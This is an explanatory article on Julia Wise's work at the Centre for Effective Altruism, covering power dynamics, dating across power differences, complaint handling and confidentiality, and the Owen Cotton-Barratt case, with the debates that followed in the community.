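# Julia Wise on power, dating and trust in effective altruism and AI safety

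## Julia Wise's role and her account of where power comes from

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them, usually through donations or their choice of career. It took shape about 15 years ago. Its causes include global health, animal welfare and AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement has influenced staff at OpenAI and other AI companies, particularly safety staff. In the same article, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), says that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), however,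 reports that in 2025 Coefficient Giving, the dominant EA grantmaker, put nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in grants into long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million into global health and development. Those figures cover only one funder, so both accounts may be right.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main conferences, supports student and local groups, and operates the EA Forum, where members post and debate. It had 66 core staff at the end of 2025, according to its *Building sustainable momentum*, and in July 2025 it merged with EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants. One organisation therefore employs people, decides who attends the main conferences and hands out money. Julia Wise leads CEA's community health team, which advises on and responds to problems between people in EA.

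### What a contact person is for

Wise studied sociology at Bryn Mawr College and became a clinical social worker, which in the United States requires a two-year master's degree and two years of supervised work. She worked with people in crisis in a psychiatric hospital and counselled jail inmates, including survivors and perpetrators of violence. She also volunteered on a domestic violence and sexual assault hotline. She got involved in EA around 2010 and joined CEA in 2015 to support the community. From 2017 to 2020 she was also president of Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity.

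At CEA she became community liaison, a named person to whom anyone in EA could bring a problem. Wise (2018) gave two reasons for having one. First, people who run into trouble often don't feel up to handling it alone, and it helps to have someone with experience and time. Second, a liaison who hears from several people can notice that they had bad experiences with the same person. If nobody collects their accounts, each case looks like a one-off, and whoever hears about it has little ground for doing anything. Wise and her colleague Catherine Low kept the second reason in a later description of the role.

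The reasoning works only if people bring their accounts to the same place, and someone with a grievance against an influential person has good reasons to keep quiet. Much of Wise's work has dealt with that reluctance. An earlier staff page from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) described part of her job as conveying feedback from more junior to more senior community members. Her other early work included helping people support a friend through a mental health crisis. She also restricted people's access to CEA's events over serious past behaviour, so the contact person has a good deal of power too.

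### A social community and a professional field

Wise published her main text on the subject, *Power dynamics between people in EA*, in June 2022. She starts by observing that EA is both a social community and a professional field. Members share houses, date each other and go to the same parties, and they also hire, fund and assess one another. An HR worker at an EA organisation told her of this overlap, "Boy, is it complicated and strange." For example, an applicant's housemate may be on the panel that reads their grant application, and a former partner may be the obvious person to ask for a reference.

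Wise thinks that for many people who work in EA, having friends, housemates and partners within the community is well worth the care it requires. Junior people often sense, correctly, that senior people are assessing them as future grantees or hires, so lunch feels a bit like a job interview. Other junior people don't realize this is happening.

One reader who replied to the post had recently started working full-time on an EA project and found it jarring that, by their estimate, more than half the people at some social events were professional stakeholders. Another reader, who came from medicine, said that field fostered equally weird relationships between colleagues at every level of power. Wise's post opens by saying that power differences affect how people interact in any field, and she doesn't claim that EA is unique. EA may differ from other fields in how few funders it has. CEA lists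 dependence on a single funder among the risks to the movement. A doctor who falls out with one hospital can usually apply to another, while a researcher who falls out with the main funder of a small field has fewer places to go.

### Seven sources of influence

Wise lists funding first among the sources of power. Grantmakers have influence over funding, as do major donors to an organisation and people whom grantmakers know and listen to. This last group doesn't approve grants, but a doubt raised by one of them could lead a grantmaker to reject an application. Wise gives the example of two people who each came to her while they were considering a relationship with each other. One worked at a main source of funding in the area where the other hoped to work. In AI safety, a single funder can support many organisations. When a commenter on the EA Forum listed five organisations, including METR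 and Apollo, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, Wise pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the last year.

A job or a board seat also gives people power, and that power extends well beyond their own duties. Staff who have no part in hiring can still affect whether their employer takes someone on, for instance by mentioning over coffee that an applicant was hard to work with. Colleagues' impressions can also count towards promotion. Many people in EA hold several such positions. Low, for example, takes community members' reports at the Centre for Effective Altruism, advises EA Funds and sits on the boards of two other organisations, according to the Centre's *Meet the team* page.

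Wise uses "network" to mean friendships and the ability to make introductions. Someone with no budget or staff may still be able to get a newcomer a half-hour meeting with the head of a research group, so the newcomer will hesitate to annoy that person.

Gatekeeping is control over who gets into events, retreats, offices and parties. The organiser of an invitation-only retreat has it for a weekend, and the manager of a shared office has it every day. Organisations can also use it against each other. In September 2026 Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform, announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, former head of the trading firm at the centre of the FTX cryptocurrency fraud. According to Toon (2026) in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, Robinson replied that CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform through its programmes, including recruiting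 booths at events. Wise did not have this power herself. In a comment that appears to be about the same hire, though she named nobody, she said her team had received about 16 hours' notice and gave her opinion: "don't hire someone with a fraud conviction for a finance or philanthropy role."

Age matters because, in Wise's impression, people under about 25 often give others' opinions more weight and find it harder to say clearly that they are uncomfortable, though this won't be true of everyone. This is relevant to CEA because it supports many university groups. Wise advises student organisers to say openly that some members may think students should continue their degrees and explore careers, while others may think they should drop out to work urgently on tiny AI safety projects. A 19-year-old who hears only the second view could easily assume the movement expects students to drop out.

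An older member may keep some influence over someone who looked up to them when first getting involved, even after the two have become peers in other respects. For example, a former student who now runs an organisation as large as her old group leader's might still hesitate to tell him his plan is bad.

Wise lists race and gender among the demographic and cultural sources of power, along with subtler ones such as accent or sharing more background knowledge with "the cool kids". She adds that people from cultures with higher power distance, meaning a greater acceptance of unequal authority, may be more reluctant to question those in charge. A manager can leave a meeting believing everyone agreed when one employee thought it rude to object.

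The list comes from Wise's experience as a practitioner. She cites no survey for it and doesn't rank the items by strength. It is mainly useful for widening the idea of power beyond what one person can grant or withhold, such as money, jobs, introductions and invitations, to include age, history and background. Someone may find it hard to say no to an older or better-placed person even when that person has no favour to give and no threat to make.

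Two replies to the post went further into the causes of power imbalances. One commenter proposed comparing what each person would do if the relationship ended. By this account, power depends as much on what the weaker person lacks as on what the stronger one has, and the remedies are savings, friends outside EA and skills that other employers want. This complements Wise's list, which is addressed to the stronger person. The other commenter wanted a version of EA with less severe imbalances to begin with. This reader argued that where the social scene grows out of the institutions, the institutions' power spreads into everything, and said that the EA Hotel, a residence for people working on EA projects, had felt safe by contrast. The objection has some force, because Wise asks individuals to handle power differences well but says little in the post about reducing them.

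### Why rank is unclear and changes

Wise writes of "junior" and "senior" people, but she warns that often neither of two people is clearly senior to the other. One may have more influence through a job, the other through reputation or the ability to fund projects, and at times each may feel less advantaged. Positions also change. Wise knows two people in EA who have each hired the other. Even if two people never share an employer, one may become an adviser, board member or grantmaker to the organization where the other works.

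This makes it hard to say whom her advice is for. She addresses it to people with relatively more power but adds that who they are changes with the circumstances, so a reader can't settle the question once by looking at a job title. People with more power can also easily misjudge their position. When Wise asks a community member for a favour, she doesn't feel she is pulling rank, but the other person may see the request differently and agree to something more burdensome than she intended.

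One commenter suggested the word "rank" for this, meaning how much weight others give a person's voice, whatever their title. In the commenter's example, a volunteer of many years who knows everyone and remembers how things came to be as they are may have much more rank than a newly hired director, who will run into trouble within months if they rely only on their title. The commenter saw nothing wrong with rank itself, but thought it causes harm when a group pretends to be flat. Members with little rank then can't understand why they get nothing done, and those with a lot either fail to invite disagreement or avoid leading for fear of dominating.

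Wise agreed and said she thinks of it as "cred". She used herself as an example, saying that she had never been a manager but was CEA's longest-serving staff member and had standing unrelated to her formal role, so she ought to think about how to use it responsibly. Wise and Low name Nicole Ross as Wise's manager in their text, but Wise has since become head of the team.

### Where policy ends and personal conduct begins

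Wise thinks organisations should have formal policies for clear differences in power, such as when one person manages another or decides on another's grant. These might include policies on conflicts of interest, which are personal ties or stakes that could bias a professional decision or appear to. She also wants policies on dating within an organisation or between a grantmaker and a grantee. She considers formal policies "too heavy-handed" for the many smaller differences in power, and asks people to adjust their own behaviour in those cases.

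The line between formal and informal power roughly follows what an organisation can see and control. An employer knows who reports to whom, and a funder knows who receives its money. Neither can easily write rules for a former mentor at a party, or for a couple who work at two different organisations. As a result, some influence over money remains informal. A policy can require a grantmaker to step out of a decision about a partner, but it can do less about a friend whose opinion the grantmaker trusts.

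Wise says she and her husband have agreed that if he has a complaint or request for an organisation where she works or sits on the board, he will use the same process as anyone else. She also has to tell her coworkers to treat his requests like anyone else's, because otherwise they might assume she would answer him at home.

### Her current post and main texts

CEA now lists Wise as Community Health Lead. Three colleagues, including Low, are community liaisons. Another of the three, Jonathan Mannhart, built the community health framework for ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps. Since early 2025, Wise has mostly posted about related subjects such as mental health, parenting, donating and the history of diversity efforts in EA. In April 2026 she posted CEA's *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture*, which points organisers to guidance on codes of conduct and on appointing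 their own contact people. It encourages organisers to contact the community health team early, before a problem escalates, and warns that the team must inform CEA's legal team of any concern about a CEA employee.

Her advice on power, complaints and trust is spread over the following texts, most of which appear with their dates in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our writing & resources*:

- January 2018: her description of the contact person's role
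- June 2022: *Power dynamics between people in EA*
- August 2022: *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*
- November 2023: *COI policies for grantmakers*, *Resource on whistleblowing and other ways of escalating concerns* and *Takes from staff at orgs with leadership that went off the rails*
- November 2023: *Advice for EA boards*, with Ozzie Gooen, and *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, with Gooen and Sam Donald
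- February 2024: *Things to check about a job or internship*
- September 2024: *Contact people for the EA community*, with Catherine Low and Charlotte Darnell
- April 2026: *Resources for group organizers on supporting a good culture*

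## How senior people should treat junior people, at work and in dating

Much of Wise's advice to senior people is about how hard it can be for others to say no to them. A junior person who can't comfortably refuse may do favours they have no time for, praise a plan they doubt or accept a hug they don't want, and the senior person sees only agreement. In *Power dynamics between people in EA*, Wise therefore advises senior people to change how they ask for things.

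### Favours, opinions, touch and social occasions

Wise suggests asking fewer favours of people who might feel uncomfortable refusing. When a request is optional, the senior person should say so and offer an easy way to decline. For example, someone who wants comments on a draft could email five people and add that they needn't reply. A junior person may not believe "no pressure", so asking less often probably helps more than softening the request.

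Junior people also tend to adjust their opinions to what they think a senior person believes or wants to hear, sometimes without knowing it. Wise suggests that senior people let them speak first, allow time for half-formed thoughts and offer some of their own. She also wants senior people to show appreciation when someone disagrees, volunteer criticisms of their own work and point to changes they made because of critical feedback. Without seeing such changes, a junior person can't tell whether a senior colleague took the criticism seriously or was just being polite.

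She also recommends stating cruxes, the considerations on which a view depends. A manager might say that her plan makes sense only if a grant arrives by June, and that she wouldn't expect anyone who doubts it will to agree with her. A junior colleague can then disagree about the grant without seeming to attack the manager's judgement.

Wise describes a senior woman who hugged people a lot at work. The woman took a long time to realize that one junior colleague preferred less physical contact than most people and probably hadn't felt able to refuse the hugs. Wise doesn't recommend any steps based on this story, but the obvious ones are for senior people to let junior colleagues initiate hugs and to stop treating an accepted hug as proof that the other person wanted it.

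Social occasions need more judgement. Some junior people feel on trial, and Wise suggests giving them casual time and talking about things other than work. Others don't notice that people are assessing them, and she suggests warning them. A senior person has to work out which kind of newcomer they are talking to, since the warning could make an anxious person more anxious. At least some people need it. Sara Elsholz replied to *Power dynamics between people in EA* on 2 June 2022 that when she first got more involved, she had been surprised that people were assessed in social situations.

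### What dating across power levels can cost

Wise's dating advice covers everything from hookups to long-term relationships, and she says much of it still applies after a relationship ends. She sees benefits in dating within EA, which she says has lots of interesting, thoughtful people. Partners who are both in EA share values, understand why the other's work matters and can pass on advice, knowledge and contacts. But confidentiality gets harder, because someone whose partner knows all their colleagues can give away a secret by going conspicuously quiet at dinner.

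The standard worry about a senior person dating a junior one is favouritism: the junior partner gets a grant or job that should have gone to someone else. Wise mentions this but says more about how the junior partner can lose out:

- The senior partner may be so careful to avoid favouritism that they end up disfavouring the junior one.
- The junior partner may not apply for money or jobs where the senior one is involved, for fear of seeming to take advantage.
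- A conflict of interest policy may keep the junior partner out of an organisation that the senior one runs.
- Other people may put the junior partner's success down to the relationship and underrate their talent.
- The junior partner may find it harder to set boundaries or leave, even after entering the relationship with full consent.

In September 2023, a commenter called Elizabeth described what may be a case of this in reply to Rockwell's *An Incomplete List of Things I Think EAs Probably Shouldn't Do* (2023). A friend of hers had done hundreds of hours of unpaid work for EA causes, although worse projects in the same subfield regularly got funding. The friend, whose partner worked at a major grantmaker, wasn't assertive enough to press the matter. This is one friend's account, but it suggests that strict rules against favouritism can hurt the people they are meant to protect.

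The senior partner also risks being seen as acting unethically, whether or not they are, and being blamed more if the relationship goes badly. Their career may suffer if people think they handled a conflict of interest poorly.

Many people believe they would handle all this responsibly. Wise calls this the inside view, a judgement based on what someone knows of their own case, and warns against relying on it entirely. Only some people turn out to be more or less right about themselves. A commenter called tobyj added on 9 June 2022 that people have a lot to gain from deceiving themselves when their social, romantic and professional lives are all at stake at once.

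Two of Wise's examples show how a change in jobs can complicate an earlier relationship. In one, two colleagues considered hooking up casually but decided against it. When their organisation later changed so that one managed the other, they were relieved that they had kept things simpler. In the other, two people had a friendship with some romantic or sexual elements, and years later one became the other's supervisor. The junior person felt very uncomfortable about how the earlier relationship had gone and worried that it was affecting their treatment at work. At the junior person's request, Wise spoke to the senior person and some colleagues. The two then talked, the senior person apologised, and both felt relieved.

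### Steps before and during a relationship

Wise advises people considering a relationship to talk early about how it might affect each of them. For example, they could discuss whether it would stop them working at the same organisation, or what would happen if one of them is involved in funding and the other applies. They won't foresee every odd situation, so she also suggests asking whether they are willing to accept more complexity in general.

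Asking someone out can put pressure on them, so Wise lists indirect ways to find out whether they are interested. On the website Reciprocity, people mark which of their Facebook friends they would like to date, and a friend sees this only if the interest is mutual, so a junior user never has to refuse anyone. People can also write a "date me" document describing what they are looking for and let readers respond. She also mentions using a friend as a go-between, though the junior person still has to give someone an answer.

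Wise advises going slowly once a relationship is under way and encouraging the junior partner to think before it moves to a new level. She says this shouldn't happen while either partner is drunk, high or particularly vulnerable emotionally. She also asks people to be meticulous about consent and to have someone they trust watch for problems they might miss.

Polyamory, which means having or being open to several romantic relationships with everyone's knowledge and consent, adds more people to consider. Wise warns that open communication may not reveal every problem. For example, some people in EA have told her or others that they aren't comfortable applying to their partner's partner for funding. An anonymous woman in the San Francisco Bay Area made a similar point in *Polyamory and dating in the EA community*, posted on 13 February 2023. She had heard an estimate that perhaps 60% of EA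 members in the Bay Area were polyamorous, though she said most members elsewhere were not. She and her partner had agreed not to date anyone the other worked closely with or was very likely to. She recommended Wise's post for other places to draw a boundary.

Wise also offers a more cautious option, which is to start no new sexual or romantic relationships with people in EA. She says someone might choose this because some of their past relationships ended badly or involved drama, because their position makes things especially complicated (for example, they head an EA organisation or a grantmaking project), or because they just don't want to think about power dynamics.

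### The funder's employee

Wise's most detailed example of advising a couple involves the funder's employee and the person who hoped to work in the same area. She talked with them about what would happen if the junior person applied for the funder's money. Under the funder's policy, the senior person would be recused from the decision. Wise also offered to help the junior person find other funders, in case they didn't want to apply to their partner's employer.

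Recusal deals with bias in the decision, but it doesn't help an applicant who feels too awkward to apply. Wise offered to help people in that position. How much such help can achieve depends on how many other funders the field has.

In September 2023 a commenter called Linch, replying to Rockwell, described a nearly identical case in which a grantmaker abstains from all decisions about the organisation of someone they might date. Linch thought this kind of recusal was fine at a well-run funder but concerning at a badly organised one. Guy Raveh replied that if the remaining grantmakers are all close friends of the recused grantmaker, their friendship may still influence how they treat the applicant.

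A very small funder may have nobody else to make the decision. Jeff Kaufman, Wise's husband, discussed this problem in *Consent Isn't Always Enough* (2023). If a funder has only one grantmaker in an area, he wrote, the funder could commit not to fund the partner's organisation, or the grantmaker could leave or pass up the relationship. He thought all of these options had significant downsides. Kaufman said he hadn't shown Wise the essay and didn't know her views, so it shouldn't be read as hers.

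The junior person in Wise's example had not yet applied for a grant. In *COI policies for grantmakers*, she later recommended that grantmakers not ask out or date people who already have a grant, with a possible exception once time has passed and roles have changed.

### Calls for firmer limits

Some early readers wanted more caution. On 6 June 2022 Holly K, the commenter from medicine, pointed out that people can choose not to date within EA. She had found it grounding to have a partner who knew nothing about her professional world, and unpleasant to run into an ex several times a day. Three days later tobyj, who also advised people to build savings and friendships outside EA, recommended setting "clearer and harder boundaries than feels necessary", such as never dating current or likely future colleagues.

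Wise's post already allows for Holly K's choice, so the two differ mainly on how strongly to recommend it. The rule about likely future colleagues is harder to assess. Wise's remarks on how often positions change support it, but they also make it very broad, because almost anyone in a small field could become a colleague. Savings and outside friendships help a junior person even if the senior one ignores all of Wise's advice.

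The debate became much more heated in February 2023. Seven women connected to EA had told TIME of misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault, and Owen Cotton-Barratt had resigned from a board at Effective Ventures (EV), the charities that then housed CEA, over his conduct towards women. Late that month a pseudonymous member posted *Consider not sleeping around within the community*. The post named three traits that increase the risk of harm: high status in EA, being a man who pursues women, and social clumsiness. The author, who admitted to having two of these traits, wrote that anyone with at least two should consider avoiding casual sex and casual dating within EA.

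A woman in her late 20s replied that she would not be part of a community that treated consensual behaviour between adults as its business. The suggestion reminded her of purity culture. Kaufman asked whether she would leave it to grantmakers and grantees to decide for themselves. She said no, the community should discourage those relationships, but going further crossed her boundaries. He then asked about managers and the people they manage, senior and junior researchers in the same field, and organisers and newcomers. Few people in this debate defended having no limits at all, so they disagreed largely about cases like these. Wise's advice is most useful in the cases that no formal policy covers.

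Kaufman argues that a couple's good judgement may not be enough. He imagines a grantmaker and a grantee who understand power dynamics, communicate very well and have the best intentions. Even then, other grantees may feel they should sleep with grantmakers too, donors may doubt the grantmaker's judgement, and people with bad motives may seek grantmaking jobs because the community tolerates such relationships. Wise's steps are mainly about how a relationship will affect the two people in it, so they would miss some of this harm. But the formal policies she calls for would cover relationships between grantmakers and grantees, where Kaufman's argument is strongest.

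The argument resumed on 8 September 2023, when Rockwell listed practices that EA members should either avoid or seriously analyze for risk. They included dating a coworker, one's funder or grantee, or the partner of one's funder or grantee. Kaufman replied with counterexamples from his own work. In about 2018, two people on his team of about 20 at a technology company realized they liked each other. They told their manager and HR, one of them moved to another team, and five years later they were still together. Kaufman agreed that managers shouldn't date people who report to them.

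Rockwell replied that most of the practices might be fine nine times out of ten and bad enough the tenth time to outweigh the rest, though she wasn't sure of the probabilities. She added that Kaufman, as the husband of a community health professional, was unusually well placed to handle such situations. DanielFilan objected that work is one of the main places people meet partners, so a rule against dating coworkers would mean giving up a lot of romance. Both sides were guessing about how often these relationships go wrong. Nathan Young ran an anonymous poll in which, by an early count, 87% disagreed with the statement that EA members should not date coworkers. He warned that he had picked his examples selectively, and an opinion poll can't show how much harm such relationships do.

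### Defences of the overlap between work and social life

In *In (mild) defence of the social/professional overlap in EA* (9 February 2023), Amber Dawn argued for leaving people's relationships alone. She said she worked mostly for EA clients and was dating two people in EA. She trusted colleagues more when they were friends, could be more honest with them and felt more motivated to do good work for them. She accepted that the overlap creates conflicts of interest and excludes people outside the social scene. The overlap had also made it hard for her to think clearly about EA's ideas, because every part of her life depended on the community. But she saw no way to reduce it without persuading people to give up relationships they wanted, and she thought social pressure did harm even without an enforced rule.

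Jack Lewars, a charity chief executive, replied on 17 February that he knew of nobody who wanted to ban relationships. He wanted employers to make staff disclose them, and to explain in advance how the employer would manage any conflict, so that people could choose knowing the consequences. Amber Dawn would congratulate a manager and a report who fell for each other, and find the report another manager. Lewars thought that might not work in a team of five, where the new manager's boss could be one of the couple.

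Amber Dawn's objection mostly doesn't apply to Wise's post, because Wise acknowledges that relationships within EA have real benefits and leaves most decisions to the people involved. In the same discussion, Peter Wildeford, who said he had a reputation for opposing mixing personal and professional life, praised the post for capturing many of the trade-offs. He said it was OK, "beautiful even", for people in EA to date each other, as long as they did so with a lot of thought and care.

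Others argued about what the community is for. RomanHauksson wrote on 9 February that EA exists to improve the world, not to make its members' lives as enjoyable as possible. The writer Ozy, in *On Demandingness, Polyamory, and Effective Altruism*, agreed that this is EA's purpose but objected to using it to limit people's love lives. Wise's advice doesn't depend on who is right, because most of the drawbacks she lists affect the couple, and someone who cares only about EA's results still has reason to worry about misdirected grants.

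Her advice has less to offer people who stay out of the social scene. S.E. Montgomery, who also replied to Amber Dawn, wrote that people who want to work in AI safety know that moving to the Bay Area will open up opportunities, some through shared houses and parties. A woman may not want to live with nine men, and other people may be unable to share a house because of their religion or social anxiety. They can miss opportunities even if no senior person treats them badly. Wise can warn newcomers that social occasions affect careers, but that doesn't help people who don't attend. Some who do attend have a different problem. One Bay Area woman, whose story Another Anonymous Account posted, said that young women who move there often get a lot of sexual or romantic attention right away.

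A few commenters wanted to reduce the power differences themselves. Agrippa asked for this on 8 June 2022. Around 1 March 2023, Amber Dawn complained in *Some stuff that frustrates me about the ‘dating within EA’ conversation* that people treated power as inevitable and relationships as optional. She wanted to give more power to newcomers, people lower in organisations and people disadvantaged by things like gender. Jamie Bernardi had disagreed with her earlier call for a flatter structure because he thought a group might only pretend to be flat. He preferred to make power explicit. Wise's post does more for Bernardi's aim than for Agrippa's, because it names kinds of influence that people tend to overlook.

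Amber Dawn also doubted that general warnings reach the right people. She argued that they would make conscientious men too anxious to ask anyone out, while predators would ignore them, and that people are poor judges of their own power. Wise helps with this last problem by listing sources of influence and suggesting that people consult a trusted outsider. Her steps are also specific enough that a careful reader needn't conclude that all dating is wrong. But they are voluntary, so a person who means to exploit someone can ignore them until somebody else finds out and intervenes.

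## Handling complaints, and the case that tested her approach

Intervening is part of the community health team's job. In *The community health team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, Wise (2022) explained how the team then handled complaints about sexual harassment and assault, needless harshness, erratic behaviour that harms others, and dishonesty. The team has since changed some of its practices.

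### What happens after a complaint

Wise first discusses with the complainant what could be done, and asks whether she may talk to the person they are complaining about. If the complainant agrees, she tells the accused what she has heard and asks whether they have anything to add. The two usually agree on the basic facts but stress different parts of the story, and they often disagree about what it means. Wise may then pass messages between them or sit in on a meeting. Some of these talks end with apologies on both sides. In other cases the two still see things very differently, and Wise may remain unsure what happened.

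The team may take no action, talk to the person about how to behave better, restrict their access to CEA's events, or tell other groups and organisations about the problem. Very rarely, it warns the public.

Some people don't want the accused to know that they spoke to anyone. Wise respects this even when a report alarms her. Some universities let staff break confidentiality for the good of the community, but she expects doing so would be worse in the long run, because people would stop telling her things. "I never want someone to regret talking to me about a problem," she wrote. Sometimes she can then do little more than listen and watch for similar reports. If more come in, the people who made them may agree to further steps, so she encourages people to tell her about minor problems too.

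### The example of Steve

Wise illustrated the hardest situation with "Steve", a composite of several real cases. Steve's ex-partner said he had intimidated her during an argument. Later, someone from an area where he used to live said that several EA groups there knew him for pushy behaviour. One local person said he had pressed to stay in their house when they wanted him to leave. Nobody who spoke to Wise wanted Steve to know who they were.

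When Steve applied to EA Global, CEA's main conference series, Wise told him he could not attend CEA's events because she had heard multiple concerns about him. He asked what they were, and she said she was sorry but didn't have permission to tell him.

Wise accepts that this could be unfair. Even several reports may give a false picture, and she says that hearing from the accused sometimes changes her understanding a lot. But doing nothing also does harm if the reports are true. Her usual compromise is to keep the person out of CEA's events, sometimes tell their local organiser what type of concern she has heard, and advise against giving them certain roles. For example, she would object to Steve being a community organiser, but usually not to him being a writer or researcher. She keeps the restrictions as private as possible to limit the damage to his reputation, though he still loses the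 chance to meet people at conferences.

She also published a table of aims that pull against each other, and said she wasn't sure the team had the balance right. In shortened form, they are:

| Aim | Competing aim |
|---|---|
| Act when there is reason to think someone is causing problems | Don't unfairly damage someone's reputation or place in EA |
| Don't stand by while people do harm | Don't take on more than the team can handle |
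| Stop people gaining status through EA that they will use to do more harm | Let people share useful research even if they have behaved badly |
| Don't let productive people get away with bad behaviour | Don't hold back hiring and projects too much when talent is scarce |
| Act firmly on behaviour that makes women uncomfortable | Leave room for dating and spontaneity, and don't make men fear ruin over one slip or a distorted accusation |
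| Show that the team acts on bad behaviour | Don't suggest that EA spaces are fully screened and safe |
| Don't turn EA into a place for rehabilitating people | Give another chance to people who have improved |

In February 2023 Wise added that by another chance she meant cases such as inappropriate comments, not assault.

S.E. Montgomery thought CEA leaned towards caution and asked whether some people felt it hadn't taken their complaints seriously. Wise replied that she was sure this had happened and was sad about it. She also knew people who thought CEA was too quick to exclude others on limited evidence.

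### A year of cases

To show how often her team excluded people, Wise summarised the cases of this kind that it handled over twelve months, roughly in 2021. She counted 19, though her list has 20 entries. They can be grouped by the main outcome:

- **Exclusion (3):** The team barred two people from CEA conferences, one of them from at least the next conference. Moderators, including Wise, removed a third person from an EA Facebook group.
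- **Conversation (5):** Wise spoke with the person whose behaviour had raised concern, and in some of these cases they apologised.
- **Advice or practical steps (8):** These included helping group organisers plan what to do if a difficult former member returned, and showing someone at an online conference how to avoid another attendee.
- **No action (4):** In two of these cases Wise looked into claims of abuse and concluded that the behaviour wasn't abusive. In another, someone told her about their own unpleasant behaviour. In the last, she declined a request for help because she didn't have the capacity.

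Exclusion was therefore uncommon, at least in a year that Wise considered fairly typical. Before one of the conference bans, she spoke to both people and saw written messages that appeared to confirm the complaint. In the other case, she mentions multiple reports and several people who refused to attend events with the banned person, but doesn't say whether she heard that person's side first.

Funders were involved in three cases. In one, a grantmaker had heard a vague report of misconduct, and Wise traced it to its source and found something more minor. In another, a grantmaker was considering a project that included someone who had lied significantly during a mental health episode. Wise talked with the person and their manager about the person's plans for avoiding a repeat, then told the grantmaker that her concerns were resolved. In the third, the team advised a funder about a grant that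 might have put its reputation at risk. Wise's advice helped the person concerned in at least two of the three cases, but the cases also show that funders listen to her.

### Whether people can safely confide in the team

Linda Linsefors objected to this connection with funders. On 26 December 2022 she quoted a May 2021 email in which Wise said people asked for her impressions of those they were considering funding. These requests made it hard to keep complaints to CEA staff separate from what funders heard.

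Wise replied the same day that she would not pass on specific facts someone had told her in confidence, such as an addiction or a failure at work. If a funder asked about that person, though, she would probably say in general terms how excited she was about their fit for the work. She wasn't sure she had ever done this based on what people told her about themselves, and said she should develop a clearer policy.

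Linsefors was not reassured. She wrote the next day that conflicts make almost everyone involved look at least a little bad, and that she didn't feel safe talking about them to someone who was also an evaluator. This is a strong objection, because if Wise sounded lukewarm about an applicant, the funder couldn't tell whether a private conversation had affected her view, and the applicant would have no chance to respond.

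The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024), in force since 11 August 2024, lets people ask the team not to share identifying details even among its own members, or not to let the accused know they spoke. The team may ask permission to take further steps but will normally accept a refusal. In *Contact people for the EA community*, Wise, Low and Darnell (2024) advised readers familiar with the older policies to read this one before sharing anything sensitive.

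There are exceptions for serious danger and legal requirements. The team may also have to pass on complaints about possible crimes or serious misconduct by people associated with EA, and about misconduct by or against people at EV, which was then CEA's parent organisation. Someone worried about this can send an assistant a list of names and ask which ones work for EV, without explaining why.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions* answer Linsefors more directly. By default, if someone privately tells the team something unflattering about themselves, the team will not use it against them, provided it has no other source. In one invented example, a woman tells the team that she left several jobs abruptly because of her mental health. If she later applied to CEA, the team would not tell the hiring manager about this.

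This rule covers the facts people disclose but is less clear about the impression they make. In January 2024 a commenter called Tiresias asked whether the team had ever advised against hiring someone because they seemed unstable while making a report. The team replied that it could not promise never to act against people who come to it, because many disputes involve complaints on both sides and such a promise would favour whoever complained first. That is a sensible reason, but someone who is distressed or angry may still hesitate to contact the team.

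### Whether the accused should know the accusation

In December 2023, after a public dispute about the EA organisation Nonlinear, the commenter TracingWoodgrains made the opposite complaint about confidentiality. He thought it extremely unwise to take serious action against people who had no chance to hear and understand the allegations. He argued that courts developed due process for good reason, and that a community that acts on hidden accusations will in time repeat the harms that led courts to develop it. He also argued that fear of retaliation alone doesn't show that an accusation is true, because false accusers and people who have misread an ambiguous situation also fear it, as victims do. If the team acted on such reports at all, he wanted "immense restraint and caution".

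Wise had anticipated part of this under the heading "EA is not the legal system". She agreed that the accused should ideally hear the evidence, but said communities have always needed some way to handle cases where that isn't possible. One of her own cases gives TracingWoodgrains some support. Someone had publicly accused an EA member of abuse, and after speaking to both people, Wise concluded that the accuser was, if anything, more in the wrong. If she had spoken to only one of them, she might have restricted the wrong person.

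The 2024 policy mostly addresses Linsefors's point rather than TracingWoodgrains's, since people can still insist that the accused never learn of their report. But it mentions a possible compromise, in which the person complaining lets the team give the accused a summary of the type of concern. Steve could then at least respond to a claim that he had refused to leave someone's home, even if he didn't know who had made it.

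### The complaint about Owen Cotton-Barratt

Wise was free to speak to the accused in the case that most damaged confidence in her work. In 2021 a woman told her about interactions with Owen Cotton-Barratt several years earlier, many aspects of which the woman had found inappropriate. Cotton-Barratt mentored researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford University. He had also joined the board of EV UK in 2020, so he helped oversee the charity that housed Wise's employer.

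Wise and the woman discussed what steps the woman wanted. Wise then talked to Cotton-Barratt about his behaviour and the power differences involved, and alerted several of his colleagues so they could intervene if they saw signs of it happening again. Researchers he mentored received an email encouraging them to bring any concerns to Wise. Cotton-Barratt apologised to the woman, who wrote to Wise that she felt relieved and appreciated her help. Wise later drew partly on this situation for her June 2022 post about power.

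Wise had told the complainant that she and Cotton-Barratt were friends. They lived in different countries and weren't close, but their families had spent time together. Wise and the complainant went ahead because they couldn't think of a better option, though the complainant thought it was unhealthy for EA that people with power were so closely connected.

Wise also knew of other situations. She had heard about one from a third party before the 2021 complaint, and learned of another afterwards when she asked a woman on a hunch. A few months before February 2023, Cotton-Barratt told her he had made someone else uncomfortable. Wise didn't contact that woman and later called this a mistake.

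TIME's February 2023 article included the first woman's account without naming Cotton-Barratt. On 3 February, Wise told the boards of EV UK and EV US that the account was about him, and he resigned from the UK board on 11 February. In *EV UK board statement on Owen's resignation*, Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues announced that an outside law firm would investigate his behaviour and the community health team's response. They said Cotton-Barratt's account differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but that he believed he had made significant mistakes.

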